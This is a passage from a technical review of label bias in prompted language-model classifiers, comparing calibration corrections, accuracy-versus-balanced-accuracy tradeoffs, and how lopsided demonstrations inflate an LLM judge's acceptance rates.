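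Lin and You partly include the missing baseline under another name. When they test what each term of the objective contributes, one version chooses the weights only to minimize errors, which is threshold tuning for accuracy. Gundem and colleagues acknowledge older methods more openly, calling their approach classical supervised learning and fitting it by logistic regression. They also ran a version with every slope fixed at 1, so that the labels could change only the shift. On Subj, a two-class test of whether a sentence is subjective, this version beat all the label-free corrections with Mistral, and the full method did better still. The comparison between these two versions holds the labels and the averaging constant, so it is the cleanest evidence that fitting a slope can improve on a shift alone, but it covers only one model on one dataset.

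## When does reducing the bias lower accuracy?

On average across seven datasets, DNIP made class accuracies more even and raised overall accuracy. But accuracy fell on some individual tasks, by as much as 10 points. Most of these losses result from how common each class is and how well the model can tell the classes apart.

### What a shift of the boundary trades

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by class prevalence (the true share of each class among the items). Balanced accuracy gives every class the same weight. With two classes, and a share *π* of positive texts:

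overall accuracy = *π* × *A*<sub>pos</sub> + (1 − *π*) × *A*<sub>neg</sub>

balanced accuracy = ½ *A*<sub>pos</sub> + ½ *A*<sub>neg</sub>

A correction that moves the boundary against "positive" raises *A*<sub>neg</sub> by some gain and lowers *A*<sub>pos</sub> by some loss. Balanced accuracy rises whenever the gain is larger than the loss. Overall accuracy rises only if

gain / loss > *π* / (1 − *π*)

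If there are nine positive texts for every negative one, overall accuracy rises only when the gain in accuracy on negative texts is more than nine times the loss on positive texts. If the classes are equally common, overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so both rise whenever the gain is larger than the loss.

The same reasoning gives the best place for the boundary. Let *f*<sub>pos</sub>(*s*) and *f*<sub>neg</sub>(*s*) be how common a score *s* is within each class, and suppose that higher scores are always better evidence for "positive". Overall accuracy is highest where a text on the boundary is equally likely to belong to either class, which happens when *π* *f*<sub>pos</sub>(*s*) = (1 − *π*) *f*<sub>neg</sub>(*s*), or

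log [ *f*<sub>pos</sub>(*s*) / *f*<sub>neg</sub>(*s*) ] = log [ (1 − *π*) / *π* ]

For balanced accuracy, the right-hand side is zero, so the best offset, unlike the one for overall accuracy, does not depend on prevalence.

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) proved a related result about fairness between demographic groups. When a decision boundary moves, the change in accuracy depends only on the items it crosses, weighted by how certain their labels are. Flipping the prediction for a text that is equally likely to be positive or negative doesn't change accuracy on average, while flipping a text that is 95% likely to be positive from positive to negative loses an average of 0.9 correct answers. The same logic applies to label bias, so a correction loses little accuracy when it moves the boundary across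 few items, or only across items whose labels are uncertain.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's log-odds are normally distributed with variance 1 in each class, and with a mean of +1 for positive texts and −1 for negative ones. An offset of 1.5 towards "positive" then moves the means to 2.5 and 0.5. The table compares three boundaries.

| | Positive texts correct | Negative texts correct | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy, 95% positive |
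|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset left in | 99% | 31% | 65% | 96% |
| Offset removed | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Batch mean subtracted | 54% | 97% | 76% | 56% |

When half the texts are positive, overall accuracy equals balanced accuracy, and removing the offset raises both from 65% to 84%. Per 1,000 texts, the correction fixes 266 errors and introduces 76. When 95% of the texts are positive, it fixes 27 errors and introduces 145, so overall accuracy drops from 96% to 84%, although accuracy on the negative texts still rises from 31% to 84%. For this model, the correction lowers overall accuracy when more than 78% of the texts are positive.

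The offset of 1.5 was nearly optimal for the skewed texts. With these two normal curves, the logarithm of *f*<sub>pos</sub>/*f*<sub>neg</sub> is 2*s*, where *s* is the part of the score that depends on the query. The best boundary is where 2*s* equals log(0.05/0.95), or −2.94, so *s* is −1.47 and the corresponding offset is 1.47.

Batch calibration subtracts the batch's mean log-odds, which gives the worst overall accuracy in the table. The mean is 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.4. Of this, 1.5 is the model's offset, and the other 0.9 arises because most of the texts are positive. Subtracting the full 2.4 leaves an offset of 0.9 towards "negative", so the model mislabels nearly half of the positive texts.

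Zhou and colleagues, who devised batch calibration, also describe a version that multiplies the correction by a strength fitted on labelled examples. In the worked example, the best strength would be close to zero. With the smaller PaLM 2 model, the fitted strength raised accuracy from 68.6% to 74.3% on MRPC, one of the paraphrase datasets with unequal classes, and from 75.0% to 83.9% on CB, a small inference test. But average accuracy over 13 tasks rose by only one point, because accuracy fell slightly on five of them.

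Equal class accuracies, the goal that COBias measures, are a third target. In the example, they coincide with the best balanced accuracy because the two curves are mirror images. Suppose instead that the means are still +1 and −1, but the positive texts' scores have a standard deviation of 2 and the negative texts' 0.5. Equal class accuracies then require a boundary at −0.6, where both are 79%. A boundary at −0.12 correctly classifies 71% of the positive texts and 96% of the negative ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. Requiring equal class accuracies can therefore lower accuracy by several percentage points even when the classes are equally common.

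### What evenness cost DNIP

Lin and You measured this tradeoff on Llama-2-13B by refitting DNIP with parts of its objective removed. With only the two terms that reward accuracy, average accuracy over the seven datasets rose by more than 16 points, from 59% to over 75%, and COBias fell by 13 points. With the COBias term included, accuracy rose by 8 points and COBias fell by 30. Including that term therefore reduced COBias by a further 17 points but left accuracy about 8 points lower than it was with the accuracy terms alone.

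The loss of accuracy varied by dataset. On AGNews and DBPedia, where the classes are about equally common, the full objective gave the highest accuracy and the lowest COBias of any version. On RTE, where the classes are nearly equally common, it gave the lowest COBias and the second-highest accuracy. It lost more accuracy on the other four datasets, which all have unequal classes, as expected from the weighting by prevalence.

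DDI probably accounts for most of the loss in average accuracy. An objective that rewards only accuracy should push the model towards always answering "negative", which scores about 82% on DDI. Raising DDI accuracy from 7% to 82% would add almost 11 points to the average over the seven datasets. DNIP's main result on DDI, 40%, adds fewer than 5.

In their later work on the ensemble method, Lin and colleagues argue that giving up evenness doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. On DBPedia and TREC, optimizing only the error term gave no higher test accuracy than optimizing the full objective. They suggest that the search improves the easy classes first and then does little to improve the weak ones.

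On the examples used for fitting, no correction can make fewer errors than the one that minimizes errors, so a perfect search for that correction could never give lower accuracy there than a search that includes the COBias term. The term must have helped either by guiding an imperfect search or by making the weights carry over better to new texts. Both are good reasons to include it, but making accuracy more even across classes can still lower overall accuracy.

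### Gains and losses on single tasks

The table shows DNIP's results for three of the datasets. The last column gives the accuracy of a model that always answers with the most common label.

| Dataset, model and demonstrations | Accuracy (%) | COBias (points) | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, GPT-2-XL, one | 55.4 → 50.8 | 82.4 → 7.1 | 53% |
| RTE, Llama-2-13B, one | 71.5 → 74.3 | 43.4 → 4.3 | 53% |
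| PubMedQA, Llama-2-13B, one | 55.1 → 63.1 | 61.2 → 41.1 | 55% |
| PubMedQA, Llama-2-13B, five | 70.4 → 59.9 | 52.2 → 9.6 | 55% |
| DDI, Llama-2-13B, one | 7.2 → 40.4 | 45.6 → 7.5 | 82% |

In RTE, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. About 47% of the items are "False" and 53% "True", so class sizes can't explain much of the loss in accuracy. The problem is that GPT-2-XL can hardly do the task. Lin and You report that it rarely answered "False", and its scores before the correction imply class accuracies of roughly 94% for "True" and 12% for "False", or a balanced accuracy of about 53%. After the correction, it got about half of each class right, as random guessing would.

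This outcome gets the same COBias score as 90% accuracy on every class would. Correcting the same bias in Llama-2-13B raised overall accuracy instead, because that model could tell the classes apart. In a version of the results broken down by class, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% on "False" and fell from 92% to 76% on "True". Because the classes were nearly equal in size, the 23-point gain outweighed the 16-point loss. Even so, the most accurate correction, at 75.7% overall, left the classes 13 points apart. It used another version of the objective, which penalized confusions between classes instead of gaps in accuracy.

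PubMedQA is a dataset of research questions to be answered "yes", "no" or "maybe" from the abstracts of medical papers. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) report in *PubMedQA* that 55.2% of the answers are "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". With one demonstration, Llama-2-13B leaned heavily towards "no". The table shows how two versions of DNIP changed this. The second uses the narrower, single-odd-class COBias.

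| | "Yes" correct | "No" correct | "Maybe" correct | Accuracy | COBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.2% | 93.7% | 1.8% | 55.1% | 61.2 |
| DNIP | 74.4% | 61.1% | 12.7% | 63.1% | 41.1 |
| DNIP, narrower COBias | 56.9% | 51.5% | 32.7% | 52.4% | 16.1 |

The first correction made the model answer "yes", the largest class, more often. The extra "yes" answers added 18 points to overall accuracy and the lost "no" answers took away 11, so accuracy rose. The second version made the predicted labels more equal in number, mainly by labelling more questions "maybe". Accuracy on the "maybe" class rose by 20 points, but this added only 2 points to overall accuracy, and losses on the other two classes lowered it by far more. The final accuracy was lower than the model would have achieved by answering "yes" to every question.

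Something similar must have happened with five demonstrations, when the uncorrected model was already good at the task. For three classes, COBias is two thirds of the gap between the best and worst class, so the correction shrank this gap from 78 points to 14 on average. Since "maybe" makes up 11% of the answers, getting all of them right could add at most 11 points to overall accuracy. If accuracy on "maybe" rose from near zero to 50%, that added 5.5 points. Accuracy on the "yes" and "no" questions must then have fallen by about 18 points on average to produce the overall drop of 10.5.

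DDI is even more skewed, yet accuracy rose sharply, because the model was biased against the most common class. *Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Extraction from Texts by Molecular Structure Information* (2018) reports that the challenge that introduced the dataset had 4,737 negatives among its 5,716 test items. *Relation Extraction from Biomedical and Clinical Text* (2020) reports that the copy the organizers later distributed had 4,461 negatives. With the 979 interactions, that makes 5,440 items. The smaller count reproduces DNIP's reported accuracies almost exactly, so Lin and You probably used that version.

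The correction raised Llama-2-13B's accuracy on the 4,461 negative items from 0% to 42.1%, which alone added 34.5 points to overall accuracy. The model also labelled about 70 fewer interactions correctly, but this lowered overall accuracy by only 1.3 points. A correction will nearly always raise accuracy if it shifts a model's predictions towards a majority class that the model had neglected.

DNIP can still choose a boundary far less accurate than the best one. Its accuracy on DDI was 52% with 1,000 labelled examples and 40% with 9,500. Lin and You note that COBias fell further at the same time, and that accuracy on RTE also tended to decline as COBias improved. More labels let the search estimate its objective more accurately, but that objective put even accuracy across classes ahead of overall accuracy. Lin and You also describe the two biomedical datasets as more sensitive to the trade-off.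 These two have the largest majority classes of the seven datasets, which would explain the sensitivity regardless of their subject matter.

### Estimating prevalence without labels

Aiming for overall accuracy requires knowing how common each class is where the model will be used. The model's own answers are a poor guide to this, because its average prediction depends on both the offset and the prevalence, and one number can't determine two unknowns. In the worked example where half the texts are positive, the model labels 84% of all the texts positive. Anyone who took 84% as the true share would mistake the bias for evidence that an offset towards "positive" was justified.

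Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, keep the two apart by asking the user for the prevalence. Their method runs the model on unlabelled texts, averages the class probabilities and adds this shift to each class's log-probability:

shift for *y* = log (assumed prevalence of *y*) − log (average predicted probability of *y*)

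If the user assumes that all classes are equally common, the method behaves much like batch calibration, except that it averages probabilities rather than their logarithms. It restores the lean toward more common classes that batch calibration removes if the user knows the true class proportions.

For the skewed texts in the worked example, the average predicted probability of "positive" is 0.88. With an assumed prevalence of 0.95, the method adds 0.95 to the log-odds and reaches 95% accuracy, compared with 56% for batch calibration. This is still slightly worse than leaving the predictions uncorrected, because the model's log-odds are only half as large as the evidence warrants. At a prevalence of 95%, the total offset should therefore be 1.47, not 2.94. A shift based on prevalence alone is correct only if the model's confidence is also correct, so a fitted slope can help.

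Estienne and colleagues tested GPT-2-XL on four datasets. Using only a few dozen unlabelled texts, their method beat both the uncorrected model and contextual calibration, and did about as well as logistic regression fitted on labelled data. But only TREC had clearly unequal classes, and its largest class made up 28% of the test items, so these tests can't show how well the method works when the classes are heavily skewed.

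Prevalence can also change after someone has chosen a correction. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) give the example of a bank that sorts customer messages in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*. Normally, one message in ten is a complaint, but after a service outage, four in ten are. The odds of a complaint have risen from 1:9 to 4:6, a factor of six, so an ideal classifier would raise the log-odds of "complaint" by log 6, or about 1.8, for every message.

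Iqbal and colleagues tested whether a method without labels could make this kind of adjustment. They studied models that return probabilities for a list of options, including the commercial model Jev and several open models of 4 and 9 billion parameters, all without demonstrations. By resampling the test items of five datasets, they changed how common each class was and kept the texts within each class the same. The adjustment uses expectation–maximization, a standard way of estimating hidden quantities by repeated guessing:

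1. Average the model's predictions on an ordinary sample. This is the model's implicit prior.
2. Average its predictions on the new batch, as a first estimate of the new class shares.
3. Multiply each class probability by the ratio of the new share to the implicit prior, and rescale the results to sum to one.
4. Average these adjusted probabilities to get a better estimate, and repeat from step 3 until it settles.

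For example, if the model's average probability for "hate" is 40% on the ordinary sample and 55% on the new batch, the first adjustment multiplies the odds of "hate" by 1.8 for every text.

The study measured calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rather than accuracy itself. The method's benefits were small. Under simulated shifts, it lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 points on financial sentiment and 1.8 points on hate speech, with no significant change on the other three datasets. The error on hate speech was still 25%, compared with 7% after a correction fitted on labelled data.

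Replacing the implicit prior with the true class shares raised Jev's calibration error on financial sentiment from 8.9% to 17.2%, compared with 10.7% without correction. Jev gave "neutral" an average probability of 41% on the ordinary sample, although 60% of the texts were neutral. A method that starts from 60% treats this lower average as a drop in the share of neutral texts rather than as the model's bias, so it lowers the probability of "neutral" further.

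Starting from the implicit prior avoids this mistake because the method then responds only to changes in the average prediction. For the same reason, it doesn't remove the initial label bias. When Iqbal and colleagues kept the original class frequencies, the method changed Jev's calibration error on these two datasets by less than half a point.

*GRAFT* (2026), a method for models that match images with text, also estimates class shares from the unlabelled batch. It uses them mainly to discount classes that seem absent. In a batch of 64 images with 1,000 possible classes, it gives a class with 16 images a prior probability more than 30 times that of a class with none. This makes sense when most classes are absent. In a model close to label collapse, however, the neglected class would also look absent, and discounting it would make the collapse worse.

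A small random sample of labelled texts avoids the problem, even if its estimate of the label shares is imprecise. If 5% of texts are negative, a sample of 100 will typically give an estimate between 3% and 7%. In the worked example, the offsets for those two shares both give an accuracy within 0.2 points of the best possible, because the texts near the best boundary have the most uncertain labels.

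Some losses of accuracy come from a poor estimate of the correction rather than a trade between classes. Contextual calibration lost accuracy on MMLU because it estimated the offset badly, which also made the answers less even. Iqbal and colleagues found something similar on financial sentiment and hate speech, where contextual calibration lowered macro-F1 by 7.6 to 27 points in every model they had not trained on the task. When overall accuracy falls but balanced accuracy rises, the correction has traded accuracy on one class for accuracy on another, whereas a fall in both means it has misplaced the decision boundary.

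### Which errors matter?

The choice between overall and balanced accuracy is a choice about how bad each kind of error is. If an error on a negative text is *c* times as bad as one on a positive text, the best boundary satisfies

log [ *f*<sub>pos</sub>(*s*) / *f*<sub>neg</sub>(*s*) ] = log [ *c* × (1 − *π*) / *π* ]

Overall accuracy corresponds to *c* = 1. Balanced accuracy corresponds to *c* = *π*/(1 − *π*), which cancels the prevalence. When 95% of the texts are positive, maximizing balanced accuracy means counting one error on a negative text as much as 19 errors on positive texts. That weighting might be right for a given use, but only by coincidence, because the 19 comes from the class sizes and not from the harm the errors do.

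The table shows the results of applying three offsets to 10,000 texts from the skewed version of the worked example. Each offset is the best or nearly the best for one value of *c*.

| Offset towards "positive" | Errors on positive texts | Errors on negative texts | Total errors | Cost if *c* = 5 | Cost if *c* = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 59 | 346 | 405 | 1,789 | 6,633 |
| 0.67 | 453 | 185 | 638 | 1,378 | 3,968 |
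| 0 | 1,507 | 79 | 1,586 | 1,902 | 3,008 |

If labeling a negative text positive is five times as bad as the reverse, removing a little over half of the offset works best, and removing all of it is worse than removing none.

Overall accuracy is a suitable measure for tasks where all errors are about equally serious and the test set has the same mix of classes as the texts the model will classify. Sorting news stories into sections might meet both conditions. Many test sets have a different mix because their makers chose it. A model tuned for accuracy on a test set with equally common classes has its decision boundary in the wrong place for messages in which one class is rare.

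The main advantage of balanced accuracy is that it doesn't change with prevalence, so it allows fair comparisons between test sets with different class mixes. It is also a reasonable default when nobody knows what the mix will be. It makes it easy to spot a model that ignores the query, because such a model scores 50% with two classes however skewed they are. However, rare classes make balanced accuracy noisy. TREC's test set has 500 questions, of which about 2% ask what an abbreviation stands for. One more mistake on these ten or so questions lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points and balanced accuracy over the six classes by about 1.7.

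The case for minimizing COBias is weaker, because COBias can fall when a strong class simply gets worse, as it did with GPT-2-XL on RTE, which helps no one. Lin and You argue that more even class accuracies make the user experience smoother and reduce safety risks, and a class that a model almost never recognizes is a problem. But balanced accuracy gives rare classes the same weight as common ones without rewarding a drop in any class's accuracy. If every class needs some minimum accuracy, one can set that minimum as a constraint and maximize accuracy within it.

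When errors have identifiable consequences, it is better to estimate how much harm they do, even roughly. On DDI, always answering "negative" finds no interactions. The uncorrected Llama-2-13B gives about 390 of the 979 interactions the right type, but it also raises a false alarm on all 4,461 negative items. DNIP reduces the false alarms to about 2,580 and the correctly typed interactions to about 320, which is roughly 26 fewer false alarms for each interaction it no longer types correctly. A pharmacist who has to check every alert might accept that trade-off, while someone screening for rare but deadly combinations might not.

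## What happens when a biased few-shot classifier is put to use?

Developers often use prompted classifiers to grade the answers of other language models. They call such a grader an LLM judge and often use its verdicts to decide which system is better. If the judge is biased towards "accept", a system's published score can rise even though the system hasn't improved.

### A judge with lopsided examples

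Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the verdicts in a judge's few-shot examples can cause this. An open model, LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, answered questions about short videos. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then compared each answer with a reference answer and gave the more likely of two verdicts, "Yes" (accept) or "No" (reject). The judge saw only text, and its prompt included four examples with their verdicts.

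The researchers took 200 questions each from NExT-QA, where the reference answers are often phrases, and MSVD-QA, where most are single words. They kept the video model's answers identical and changed only the judge's examples. Two people graded the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85%, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. In the final grades, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

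| Dataset | Examples marked "accept" | Judge accepts | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 69.5% |
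| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (first set) | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 63.0% |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 (second set) | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 70.5% |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 67.5% |

When three of the four examples were marked "accept", the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points higher than the humans' on NExT-QA and 19.5 points higher on MSVD-QA. When three were marked "reject", its rate was within 1.5 points of the humans' on both datasets.

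Overall agreement with the humans hardly reveals the problem, because the accept-heavy set scored between the two balanced ones on both datasets. Accuracy on each class shows it much more clearly. On NExT-QA, the judge with the accept-heavy set accepted 94% of the good answers but rejected only 24% of the bad ones, compared with 68% and 62% for the judge with the second balanced set.

On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82.2% of answers with the accept-heavy examples and an average of 55.4% with the other three sets. Anyone who reported the acceptance rate as the video model's accuracy would have gained 27 points from the choice of examples. (The video model's prompt contained the examples too, and they may have changed some of its answers, so the 200 fixed answers are the cleaner evidence.)

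### Does the bias only work in one direction?

In ordinary classification, majority-label bias can favour either label, so it is odd that the reject-heavy examples had no visible effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept. Accept-heavy examples would then strengthen that tendency, while reject-heavy ones would first have to cancel it.

Their results don't fit this well. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three of four cases. Even if the judge started with a lean, a shift of 1 towards "No" would flip every answer whose log-odds lay between 0 and 1, so the acceptance rate would stay the same only if almost no answers lay in that range. A one-sided effect therefore needs many answers just below the boundary and few just above it. Ahmad and colleagues didn't record the log-odds, which they acknowledge would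 test this directly.

The content of the examples could also produce this pattern. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a 3–1 split moves the log-odds by 0.8 towards the more common verdict, and that the texts in both skewed sets add 0.7 towards "Yes". The reject-heavy set then shifts the log-odds of "Yes" by −0.1 and the accept-heavy set by +1.5. The study had only one set of each kind, so we can't separate the effect of the split from that of the texts. MSVD-QA doesn't help, because the researchers reused the same examples there.

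The accept-heavy set also had a different mix of questions, with two about the order of events and one about causes, while the other sets had one about order and two about causes. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this can't explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, because acceptance rates for different types of question differed by only about 9 points. But those rates are for the questions being graded, so they can't be used to limit how much the questions in the examples might affect the judge's decisions.

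Prompts with a single example give some further evidence on the direction of the bias. Acceptance was higher after an "accept" example than after a "reject" one, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 points on MSVD-QA. On MSVD-QA, most of that gap came from lower acceptance after "reject" examples. The judge accepted 77.7% of answers with no examples, 78.4% after an "accept" example and 71.0% after a "reject" one. Changes in the video model's answers may have contributed, but these results give little support for a bias that only inflates scores. Acceptance also differed by 12 points between the two "reject" examples.

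With only 200 items per dataset, chance could move the 29.5-point gap for the accept-heavy set by about 7 points either way, which would still leave it very large. The 1.5-point gap for the reject-heavy set has a similar margin, so the test could have missed a drop of several points. The results are good evidence that this accept-heavy prompt inflated the judge's scores, but weak evidence that reject-heavy prompts don't lower them.

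Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the verdicts in the examples and averaging over several sets of examples. Averaging may matter just as much as balancing. In their first trial with one example, the score on NExT-QA rose by 16.1 points over using no examples, but the average rise over five different examples was 5.9 points, which could be chance. Balancing doesn't make the judge reliable, since its agreement with the humans was only 59% with one of the balanced sets.

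The test also used only one small judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were less affected by the order of the two answers they compared. Swapping the answers changed 32% of verdicts for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for MiniMax models. Demonstration bias might also be smaller in stronger judges, but that study didn't measure it.

### Finding faults in system logs

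Ahmad and colleagues expect contextual or batch calibration to fix their judge but tried neither. *TriCalRAG*, the benchmark for diagnosing computer failures, tested both on its own task, in which a model reads five consecutive lines of a system's log and decides whether they show an anomaly. Half of the items contain one. Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B classified items from four systems. Their prompts contained no examples, two fixed examples, or three labelled past incidents that a search tool had retrieved for their similarity to the item.

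The researchers counted a combination of model, system and prompt as badly skewed if the model called fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the items anomalous. For each kind of prompt, the table shows how many of the eight combinations were badly skewed when the researchers read the decision from the label probabilities.

| Prompt | No correction | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 | 3 | 6 |
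| Two fixed examples | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Three retrieved incidents | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total, out of 24 | 11 | 10 | 12 |

Neither correction helped much, and contextual calibration skewed two combinations that had been fine. The researchers conclude that correcting a fixed label preference can't reproduce what retrieval does.

Label bias could still have contributed to the original skew, because a correction can also fail by estimating the offset badly. The result for batch calibration is particularly surprising because it reliably rebalanced the collapsed models of Guo and Yuan. A few extreme scores could have distorted the average, or the implementations may have differed.

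Some of the skew probably comes from missing evidence. In HDFS, one of the four systems, an anomaly label applies to a whole block of data, and the log lines about that block may be far apart. Five consecutive lines may therefore contain no sign of the fault, in which case the offset determines the answer.

The vocabulary of the logs may also contribute. Without examples, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reported too many anomalies on BGL and Thunderbird and too few on HDFS and OpenStack. This looks like domain-label bias. But Mistral called at least 98% of the items anomalous on HDFS and OpenStack too, so the logs alone don't determine the direction of the bias. Averaging across systems can hide the problem. Claude called 52% of all items anomalous, which is almost exactly right, but the figure for individual systems ranged from 11% to 92%.

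Retrieval improved detection, with F1 scores of 0.92 to 0.94 on BGL for the two main models. The retrieved incidents give the model relevant evidence, but they also come with labels. If similar incidents usually share a label, a model that copies the most common label in its prompt will often be right, and majority-label bias becomes useful. Comparing the model with a majority vote among the three retrieved labels would show how much of the gain comes from copying. Retrieval also doesn't always restore the balance between predicted labels. On OpenStack, Claude called 18% of items anomalous without retrieval and 17% with it.

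### Rating on an ordered scale

Models also rate texts on scales, for example from 1 for "very negative" to 5 for "very positive". In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reversed the numbering, relabelled the demonstrations to match, and counted how many texts received a different rating. A model biased towards the number 5 would lean towards "very positive" under the original numbering and "very negative" under the reversed one.

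In ten leading models from seven companies, reversing the scale changed between 8.5% (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% of the ratings of film reviews. Some of these changes could be ordinary instability, because running the same prompt twice changed up to 16% of ratings when the models chose their answers with some randomness. In six of the ten models, reversing the scale changed significantly more ratings than repeating the prompt did.

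Wang and colleagues then tested corrections on Qwen3-8B using five datasets. Contextual calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed ratings by 3.3 points. PriDe, a method that estimates and removes a model's preference for certain answer positions, raised accuracy by 0.9 points but didn't make the ratings more stable.

It isn't clear how much of the instability was label bias. The study measured changes in ratings, not how often the model used each number, so its results could reflect either a preference for certain numbers or trouble following an upside-down scale. Three of the five datasets also have a "neutral" class. Because "neutral" is a sensible rating for "N/A", contextual calibration may penalize that label on texts that really are neutral.

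Wang and colleagues got better results by changing the task. They showed the model one reference text for each rating and asked which was closest to the new text. They repeated this with five groups of reference texts and took the most common answer. On the three datasets with more than two classes, this cut the share of changed ratings by 18.1 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points. The method takes five model runs per text instead of one, and some of the added stability probably comes from taking the most common of five answers.

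### Corrections rarely transfer

A correction would take little work if people could fit it once and keep using it. Bhatt and Ivanova tested this with RBCorr, fitting each correction on 500 labelled questions and then applying it to a different dataset, model or prompt. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction that a newly fitted correction would give.

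| What changed | Combinations tested | Successful transfers | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 912 | 21.9% | +1.3 points |
| Model | 1,008 | 10.4% | −0.1 points |
| Prompt | 624 | 10.4% | 0.0 points |

These transfers were fairly easy, because the new model always came from the same family and the new dataset always had the same type of question. However, counting a transfer as successful only if it kept 80% of the accuracy gain is strict. On multiple-choice questions, even a newly fitted correction often changed accuracy by less than a point, so whether a transfer met that threshold was largely luck. The averages avoid that problem, and they show no accuracy gain from a correction borrowed from another model or prompt.

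Corrections could also transfer between two prompts in one direction but not the other. Suppose prompt A has an offset of 2.0 and prompt B has an offset of 0.5. Applying B's correction to A reduces A's offset to 1.5. Applying A's correction to B changes B's offset to −1.5, which is three times as large and favours the other label.

### When the probabilities are missing

Most corrections also require a probability for every label, which many commercial services don't supply. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, a guide to using Claude through OpenAI's software library, lists the log-probabilities field as always empty. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned at most the five most likely tokens at each position. Five may be enough for "Yes" and "No", but not for 14 topics. In a collapsed model, where the correction most needs these probabilities, even one of two labels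 could drop off the list.

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for such settings also varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A user in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message stating that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities. Even having log-probabilities might not solve the problem, because a preference for one label may already have influenced the reasoning before the model answers.

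Bhatt and Ivanova suggest asking a closed model the same question many times and counting the answers, though they expect this to be less precise. With 100 answers and two equally likely labels, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2. If one label has a probability of 99.9%, about nine in ten sets of 100 answers won't include the other label at all, so the log-odds can't be estimated from them.

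Counting verdicts works better if the aim is to correct a total and not each answer. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge computer-written feedback on high-school students' faulty Python programs. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If *g* is the true share of valid feedback, then

share accepted = *g* × (acceptance rate for valid feedback) + (1 − *g*) × (acceptance rate for invalid feedback)

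If the classifier accepts 96% of valid feedback and 75% of invalid feedback, a system whose feedback is 90% valid scores 93.9% and one whose feedback is 80% valid scores 91.8%, so a real difference of 10 points shrinks to about 2. But if the two acceptance rates are known from a human-graded sample, one can solve the equation for *g*, the true share of valid feedback.

Jain and colleagues fitted the rates for all 14 judges together, using human grades for five of the systems that wrote feedback. The largest error in *g* was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 points for the worst single judge. The method assumes that a judge's acceptance rates are the same for every system it grades, and it doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. It also doesn't show where the leniency comes from, so the similarity to Ahmad and colleagues' accept-heavy judge isn't evidence that demonstrations caused the leniency.

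Adding more judges is less effective because they tend to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of the 14 judges rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected did better, with a maximum error of 2.8 points, but choosing that threshold also required human grades.

A constant shift can't fix every bias in a judge, even when the probabilities are available. Suppose a judge compares two answers and adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever is longer. If the longer answer comes first half the time, the average offset is zero, so batch calibration makes no correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) instead uses human preferences to fit a correction that varies with the content of the answers. The correction reduced such biases on five benchmarks and improved the judge's predictions, but the paper didn't address bias from demonstrations.

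These corrections can't handle free-text answers. *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* adjusts the vectors that represent the demonstrations until the model becomes more confident of the answers they contain. Over 12 tasks, some with free-text answers, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy from 67% to 71%. The method requires access to the model's input vectors. A gain in accuracy also doesn't show that label bias has fallen. On a true-or-false task in the same study, contextual calibration lowered the model's accuracy from 69% to 60%.

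### Who bears the errors?

When a classifier under-predicts a class, the errors affect the people who needed it to recognize that class. In Jain and colleagues' case, these would be students. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, meaning it suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program. If a school used a judge that rejects 25% of invalid feedback, out of every 1,000 comments, about 56 invalid ones would still reach students, many of whom couldn't tell that the advice was wrong.

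Under-predicting anomalies, as one model did in the log-analysis test, would affect everyone who depends on the system. With two fixed examples in its prompt, the model labeled only 1.6% of the items anomalous when half of them were, so it missed at least 97% of the anomalies. Over-predicting them burdens the engineers who have to check the alarms. Mistral, given no examples, labeled every OpenStack item anomalous, but its F1 score was still about 0.67, which makes its performance look better than it was.

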